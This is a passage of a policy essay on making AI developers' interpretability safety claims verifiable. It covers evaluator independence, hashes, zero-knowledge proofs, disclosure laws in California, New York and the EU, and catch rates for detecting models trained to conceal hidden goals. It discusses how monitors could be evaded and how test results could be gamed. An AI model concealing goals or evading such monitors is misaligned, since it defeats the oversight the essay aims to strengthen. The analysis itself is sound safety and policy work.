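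Gyges also doubts METR's independence and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors it would probably have to step aside. These ties are a weakness, but METR's published work is some evidence that it isn't mainly trying to please Anthropic. METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate and told readers in November that most of the best evidence was missing. Its dependence may affect which requests it makes more than what it writes, and outsiders can't observe that.

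Payment also ties a reviewer to the developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and said, when announcing this, that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Ownership can also create a conflict in the other direction. OpenAI and Goodfire have reportedly held talks about an acquisition or partnership. A company that hopes to be bought has a reason not to embarrass the buyer, and once bought it would no longer be an outside assessor. Goodfire also has a financial link to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. The talks matter especially for interpretability because Goodfire is the only interpretability specialist among OpenAI's four assessors, and few other firms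 could replace it. Goodfire should at least state in its published assessment whether such talks took place while it was doing the work.

### Technical ways to need less trust

Some tools let outsiders check part of a claim without depending so much on a reviewer's independence. Each covers a different part.

#### Research interfaces

Bucknall and Trager proposed research interfaces through which vetted outsiders could read and alter selected model internals without receiving the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already hosts large open models on which researchers run such experiments remotely. A developer of proprietary models could build a similar service with tighter limits.

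An interface lets an outsider test a claimed effect on prompts the developer did not choose, but it does not prove that the model behind it is the one customers use. Comparing the two models on many prompts would help, particularly if both return token probabilities, but a developer could still connect the interface to a slightly different version. The interface also does not show how many experiments the developer abandoned before publishing.

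Most of the cost is for engineering, security, vetting and computing time. The US National Science Foundation gave the Northeastern project $9 million, which is very little for a frontier AI company. A closed developer would also need to stop users from gradually extracting weights or switching off safeguards.

#### A hash of the analysis plan

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Common hash functions turn a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Before an experiment, a developer can write down its prompts, threshold and measure of success, add a long random number r, and publish

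h = H(plan, r)

When the developer later releases the plan and the random number r, anyone can recompute the hash h in less than a second and confirm that the plan has not changed. The random number keeps readers from guessing what was hashed. Without it, a reader given the hash of a model's hidden dimension could hash every number up to 20,000 almost instantly and see which one matched.

The hash proves that the plan existed in exactly that form when the developer published h. It does not prove that the developer followed the plan, reported the results honestly or wrote the plan before seeing the data. A developer could also publish 20 hashes and later reveal only the plan that worked, so readers would again not know how many experiments it had tried. Requiring the developer to number its hashes in a public list and eventually reveal every plan would prevent that, though it could still run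 experiments without listing them.

Hashes can also help make the choice of examples fair. A developer could commit to a list of 10,000 prompts, wait for a public source of random numbers to pick 40, and publish the outcome for all 40. If it left out the prompts with worse graphs, someone would notice the gap.

#### Cryptographic proofs about a model

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights, W. The developer first publishes a commitment c, which works much like a hash and fixes W. It can then prove this statement about an input x and output y:

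there are weights W and a random number r such that c = Commit(W, r) and y = M_W(x)

M_W is the computation the model performs with those weights. The output y could be something other than text, such as the score a deception detector gives to the activations at one layer. The developer could then prove that a named detector's score stayed below its threshold on a named transcript.

Such a proof rules out an invented score. It doesn't show that the detector detects deception, that the transcripts are representative or that the developer tried only one detector. It also applies only to the committed model, which may differ from the product unless the developer supplies proofs for the product's answers too. Current systems typically hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the person checking has to know which computation the proof covers. A developer that keeps its model's hidden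 dimension secret would therefore have to disclose it or find a way to disguise it.

Proving a model's run takes less computation than it used to, but still a lot. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang introduced zkLLM, which could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a single chip, while the run itself normally takes about a second or less. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it was easy to send and check.

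At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 5,000 transcripts in the hypothetical deception test would take 1,250 chip-hours, or about $3,750 at $3 an hour. For a model a hundred times larger, they would cost roughly $375,000 if costs grew in proportion to model size, and more for long coding transcripts. Newer proof systems may be cheaper. A frontier developer could afford this for one important safety claim, but not for every experiment, and it would first have to adapt the proof system to its own model.

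Secure hardware offers a substitute. Some recent AI chips can, with little loss of speed, sign a statement that they ran a particular program on particular data. The reader then has to trust the chip and its maker. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could forge such statements. A developer running the test in its own data centre has that access, so an outside party would need to operate or guard the machine.

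## Which reporting could be required while the rest stays secret?

Reviewers, hashes and proofs can confirm a number only if the developer has recorded it, and so far developers have mostly decided what to record and report. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to report on the dangers of their models. These jurisdictions' rules on redaction are also more specific than most of the reasons developers have given for leaving things out.

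### What the law already requires

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, such a company must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents the law lists include a model evading its developer's control.

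The rules on these reports don't mention interpretability. A developer that used a white-box test to assess a model would have to summarise the assessment, but one sentence about the test might be enough.

California is stricter about redactions. A company may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

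That duty covers only documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so it wouldn't have applied to a research paper like the Claude 3 Sonnet study. It also does little about unmarked omissions, because a summary leaves most things out and a developer that never writes its success rate into the report has nothing to redact.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A regulator could argue that "we found no hidden goal" is misleading if the company knew that its test missed most hidden goals, though the company could reply that the statement was true.

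New York nearly adopted stronger rules. As introduced, the RAISE Act (New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*) would have banned knowingly misleading omissions as well as statements. It would also have required developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill that passed in 2025 still required these records, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the annual audit among the duties in the version the governor signed that December.

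The governor had negotiated a rewrite, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires neither the audit nor the replicable records, and its ban on misleading statements no longer mentions omissions. Its redaction rule matches California's almost word for word. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

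However, the new text lets a state office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. So New York might be able to require some interpretability figures without passing another law, although a developer could dispute that reading in court.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to reduce that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can comply by following a code of practice or in another way, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's website.

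Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored the evaluations. It must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The samples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best cases.

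The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The examples don't include reading a model's activations, but the list isn't exhaustive. If a company relies on a white-box test to argue that its model is safe, the test would naturally count as a relevant evaluation under the chapter.

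The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold, which guards against unfalsifiable claims.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years. Companies publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The measure on these summaries doesn't require companies to mark or explain what they removed.

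| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability evidence | Not named; may form part of a risk assessment that the company must summarise | Same as California | Not among the examples; the AI Office gets all relevant evaluation results |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | AI Office's copy: national security law. Public summary: commercial information and the effectiveness of safeguards |
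| Duty to describe and justify redactions | Yes | Yes | None in the measure on public summaries |
| Full version | Company keeps it for five years | Company keeps it for five years | AI Office receives it; company keeps supporting documents for ten years |

European regulators can thus see more of the evidence, but it is clearer to readers in California that something is missing. A rule could easily give regulators that access and also require developers to show readers where they have left something out.

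The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards cover record-keeping, an auditor could confirm that a company logs its interpretability experiments, but a company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

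### What Amodei has proposed

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei supported requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, "including how they're using interpretability to test models before release". Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models for problems, at least for the time being, because the methods were so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

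That wording covers how a company uses interpretability, but not what it finds or how often its tests work. A company could comply by writing that it trained an autoencoder and looked for features related to deception. The requirement would still be worth having because a company that did no such tests would have to admit it.

In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. Those evaluators could check a catch rate only if the company had measured one, so such a law must also specify which facts the company has to record.

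Those facts are easier to specify now than in 2025. A law could require developers to report a catch rate like AuditBench's without prescribing a method for looking inside the model.

### A working analogue: reporting on written reasoning

Researchers have already tried to draw up a short list of required disclosures for a related kind of evidence. A *chain of thought* is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report on five matters:

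1. Access: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and see the relevant details of the model's architecture.
2. Naturalness: how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4.
3. Faithfulness: how well the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, according to several different tests.
4. Detection: what share of harmful behaviours gets past the monitor.
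5. Uplift: how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Detection and uplift need little adaptation for white-box evidence. Detection becomes the share of planted cases caught (Davies and Bearman count the misses instead), and uplift becomes the improvement over a test that uses only the model's outputs.

The first item shows that an architectural fact can matter for safety. Some architectures let a model do more of its reasoning internally, so its readable chain of thought may leave out the important steps. Outsiders cannot judge how much the chain of thought reveals without knowing something about the design. Davies and Bearman would share these details only with qualified parties such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, partly because competitors could use the details.

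They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had fully reported uplift and only partly reported the other four. Partial reporting typically meant that the developer had covered only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or given a summary instead of raw data.

Davies and Bearman chose their five items from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it and how likely developers are to adopt it. Access to the chain of thought scored 22 out of 25, while uplift scored 16, the lowest of the five. Yet uplift is the only one of the five that all three companies fully report, so the totals are a poor guide to what companies will disclose.

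The scoring has other weaknesses. Only the scores 1 and 5 have definitions. The original version's first author assigned the scores, and its second author reviewed them. About ten other researchers commented on the leading candidates, but nobody scored the list independently. Davies and Bearman call the exact rankings indicative.

Adding up the five scores can also rank a convenient measure as highly as a more informative one. A measure of how much the chain of thought covers scored 3 for informativeness and naturalness scored 5, but the two tied overall because the first was easier to collect and adopt. Davies and Bearman broke the tie in favour of the more direct measure. A regulator should do the same, since the easiest interpretability figures to report, such as the number of features in an autoencoder, are among the least informative about safety.

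### Let the duty depend on how the developer uses the finding

A mistake does more harm in an argument for releasing a model than in a research paper. Applying the same reporting rule to both would either burden exploratory research or require too little support for safety claims.

Researchers who publish an exploratory paper should report how many cases they tried, how they chose the ones they published, and how far their conclusion extends. This takes a few sentences, and conferences or the company's own publication policy could require it. A legal requirement isn't needed, because nobody decides to release a model based on findings like the Dallas circuit.

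A developer that reports a finding in a system card as information about the model should also state the exact version tested, the definitions behind any score and the known limits of the test. For example, the 43% figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 means little to readers who don't know what a score of 6 stands for.

The full duty should apply when a developer cites a finding as a reason to think a model is safe enough to release. One way to check is to remove the finding and see whether the case for release becomes weaker. It probably would for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's report listed interpretability investigations among its grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous goals. A developer that relies on such a finding should publish the catch rate, the comparison with a simpler method and the results of all its other white-box tests on the same question. Without that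 last requirement, it could run five tests and cite only the most reassuring result.

This kind of duty may also be easier to defend in American courts than a general demand for information, since the company can avoid it by not making the claim. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information that keeps their ads from misleading people. A developer would reply that a system card isn't an advertisement. The strength of that objection might depend on whether the developer also uses the card to sell the model.

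### Item by item

The verdicts in the last column apply to a finding that a developer cites to justify a release.

| Item | What it helps to check | Strongest reason to withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts or features tried | Whether the published successes could be luck | The team kept no count | Publish |
| How the team chose its examples | Whether the examples are typical | The effort of writing it down | Publish |
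| Success rate | How often the method works | Customers may lose confidence | Publish |
| Size of effects against a simple baseline | Whether looking inside the model added anything | The cost of running the comparison | Publish |
| Failed and contrary results | Whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim | They may reveal know-how or an unfixed flaw | Publish outcomes; show sensitive details to a reviewer |
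| Catch rate on planted cases | How much a clean result means | Descriptions of the cases could help people evade a monitor | Publish the rate; show the cases to a reviewer |
| Method code | Whether the procedure matches its description | It may expose a live monitor or a general training advance | Publish a standalone version; show the rest to a reviewer |
| Replication on an open model | Whether the method works for other people | Cost, and a weaker result on a different model | Publish |
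| Model size | Very little, unless the claim depends on scale | It helps rivals estimate running costs | Keep secret; show to a reviewer if the claim depends on it |
| Feature dictionary | Whether the labels fit and whether the team missed relevant features | It reveals the hidden dimension, and nobody can read all the sample passages | Publish samples for the features cited; show the file to a reviewer |
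| Raw activations | Every step from the model to the reported score | They can expose users' text and help imitators | Keep secret; let a reviewer compute them on chosen prompts |
| Weights | All claims about how the model computes | Theft and removal of safeguards | Keep secret; let a reviewer run experiments without copying them |

The leakage calculations showed that none of the first four items would reveal the architecture or weights. A rule on counting attempts should apply to new projects and let developers state that older projects have no log.

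Reporting failed results takes more judgment. If a failed detector contains an idea that rivals could use, the developer can write "one of our four detectors gave the opposite result" and describe the detector's design only to a reviewer. Readers would know that the evidence conflicts, even if they couldn't tell why. The developer can also withhold details of an exploitable flaw until it has a fix.

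For planted cases, the catch rate is much less sensitive than the examples behind it. Publishing that a test caught 26 of 40 models won't help anyone evade it, but publishing the 14 it missed might, because an attacker could study what they have in common. Attackers can still learn from a low catch rate that a monitor is weak, so a developer might reasonably report the rate to a regulator first and publish it after improving the monitor. Until then, the developer shouldn't cite the monitor as a reason to trust the model.

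Developers often get more credit for openness than they deserve when they release method code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or records of individual runs needed to reproduce a result. The sample is small and covers a different field, but the same problem would arise with interpretability. A reviewer should compare the code with the run records, because code alone shows only how a team could have produced a result, not what it actually did.

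A replication on an open model checks the method but not the finding about the closed model. A regulator should therefore ask for both a replication and a catch rate measured on the closed model.

Whether a developer may keep a model's size secret can depend on what it argues. If it argues that its detector is reliable because it worked on smaller models and the new one is only slightly larger, the ratio between the sizes is part of the argument, and a reviewer should see it. The developer could tell the public that the new model is "less than twice as large", which lets readers follow the argument while giving rivals only a loose bound.

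A reviewer with a feature dictionary can search for features the developer didn't mention, which readers of a published sample can't do. If a system card reports that a "deception" feature was inactive, the reviewer can look for other features that respond to lies and check whether they were active.

### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a system card contains this sentence:

> White-box testing found no evidence that the model has a hidden goal.

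Like the bare claim about deception considered earlier, this sentence gives readers almost nothing to test. Here is a version that a reader could use, with invented numbers:

> We tested the exact version we are releasing. Before the test, we fixed the prompts, the threshold and the measure of success, and published a hash of the plan. A simple classifier reads activations at one layer while the model answers 2,000 prompts, and we count the model as suspicious if its average score is above the threshold. The released model's score was below it. To measure how well the test works, we trained 40 copies of the model to pursue and conceal a hidden goal, and 40 comparison copies without one. The test flagged 26 of the first group and 2 of the second. Investigators who read only the models' outputs caught 22 of the 40 with hidden goals. The test flagged seven that they missed and missed three that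 they caught. We chose this classifier from four candidates, using a separate set of copies, and the appendix gives all four candidates' results, including those on the released model. We do not know how well the test detects goals that arise without deliberate training. We will withdraw this claim if the test catches fewer than half of a new set of 40 copies prepared by an outside evaluator. We have withheld the layer's number and the classifier's weights because they would reveal information about the model's depth and hidden dimension. An outside evaluator has seen both and checked our counts against the logs.

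None of the published numbers depends on the model's hidden dimension or number of layers, yet a reader can now work out roughly how much the clean result means. The test missed 35% of the copies with a hidden goal and passed 95% of those without one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model has a hidden goal by:

(1 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.37

The odds fall by a little under two-thirds, which is helpful but far from proof. With only forty copies, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 78%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.53. The calculation also assumes that a natural hidden goal would be as easy to detect as a planted one.

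The developer also shouldn't claim that looking inside the model worked better than examining only its outputs. The white-box test and the output-only investigators got different results on ten copies, and the white-box test did better on seven of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 34% of the time. The developer can say that the two methods together caught 29 of the 40 copies, more than either did alone.

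Outsiders could now prove the claim wrong. The test might fail on a new set of planted copies, or an evaluator might find runs missing from the counts. If someone later discovered a hidden goal in the released model, the developer could not reply that it had tested a different version.

The rewritten passage is much longer than the original sentence, but the main expense would be training the 80 copies. A developer that can't afford this could write: "We looked for signs of a hidden goal inside the model and saw none. We have not measured how often this method finds one, so we do not rely on it." This shorter version is honest and reveals nothing about the architecture.

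### Would developers game the numbers?

A developer could raise its catch rate by planting goals that are easy to find. METR made a similar criticism of the planted behaviours in Anthropic's 2025 pilot. A developer could also try several detectors on the same copies and report the best. If four detectors each have a true catch rate of 50% and their results on 40 copies are independent, the best will appear to catch about 58% on average, through luck alone. The developer in the example avoided this by choosing its classifier on separate copies.

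Davies and Bearman try to limit gaming by specifying what developers should report without specifying which test they should run, though this lets a company choose an easy test. They also rely on comparisons between indicators to reveal gaming, since it would look odd if a company's faithfulness score improved while its monitor missed more misbehaviour.

It would be safer to let the developer choose the detector and an outside evaluator choose the planted goals. Amodei describes a similar exercise in which one team introduced a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. If the evaluator kept its methods secret until the test was over, the developer could not tune its detector to the planted goals. The evaluator would need to train copies of the closed model, which it could do on the developer's machines.

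Precise numbers also make reporting requirements easier to enforce. If a company reports 26 catches and its logs contain 16, a regulator can show that the report is false. A regulator would find it much harder to disprove a statement like "white-box testing found no evidence."

### Would a reporting duty discourage publication?

The full duty applies only to safety claims, so a team publishing an interesting circuit would have little extra work. Companies might still respond by removing interpretability from their system cards, but readers would lose little if the findings removed were not supported by a catch rate.

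It would be worse if companies stopped running the tests to avoid having bad results to report. Amodei's 2025 proposal would help, because a company that had not used interpretability before release would have to disclose that. Regulators could also accept the most awkward details in confidence, as the AI Office does.

Some evidence suggests that a company will report bad news even when it expects criticism. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, this attracted significant scrutiny, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The case therefore also suggests that disclosure alone may not change a company's decisions. One voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for predicting how companies would respond to a legal duty to disclose.

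### Are the numbers meaningless without common definitions?

Comparisons between companies would be unreliable at first. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define and measure the legibility of a chain of thought differently. Ding and colleagues had a second person repeat some of their coding, and the two coders agreed less about whether researchers had disclosed how they selected results than about whether they had released files. A requirement to "disclose selection" without further detail would probably cause similar disagreements.

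But a number can be useful even if it isn't comparable across companies. Readers can learn how a test performed from a result such as "the test flagged 26 of 40 planted copies", provided the developer defines a planted copy and a flag. They can also compare one company's models if it keeps its definitions the same. When it changes a definition, it could report both the old and new figures for a single release, so that readers don't mistake the change for an improvement in the model.

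Regulators could start by defining the simplest terms. An attempt could be any run that the team logs after finalising its plan, and a success could be any run that meets the plan's standard. Catch rates will be harder to standardise, because they depend on what the evaluator planted. Davies and Bearman suggest a shared set of threat types for testing monitors, and a regulator could draw up a similar list of hidden goals for evaluators to plant in every company's models. The regulator would have to replace the goals regularly and keep the next set secret, or developers would learn to detect the particular goals on the list.
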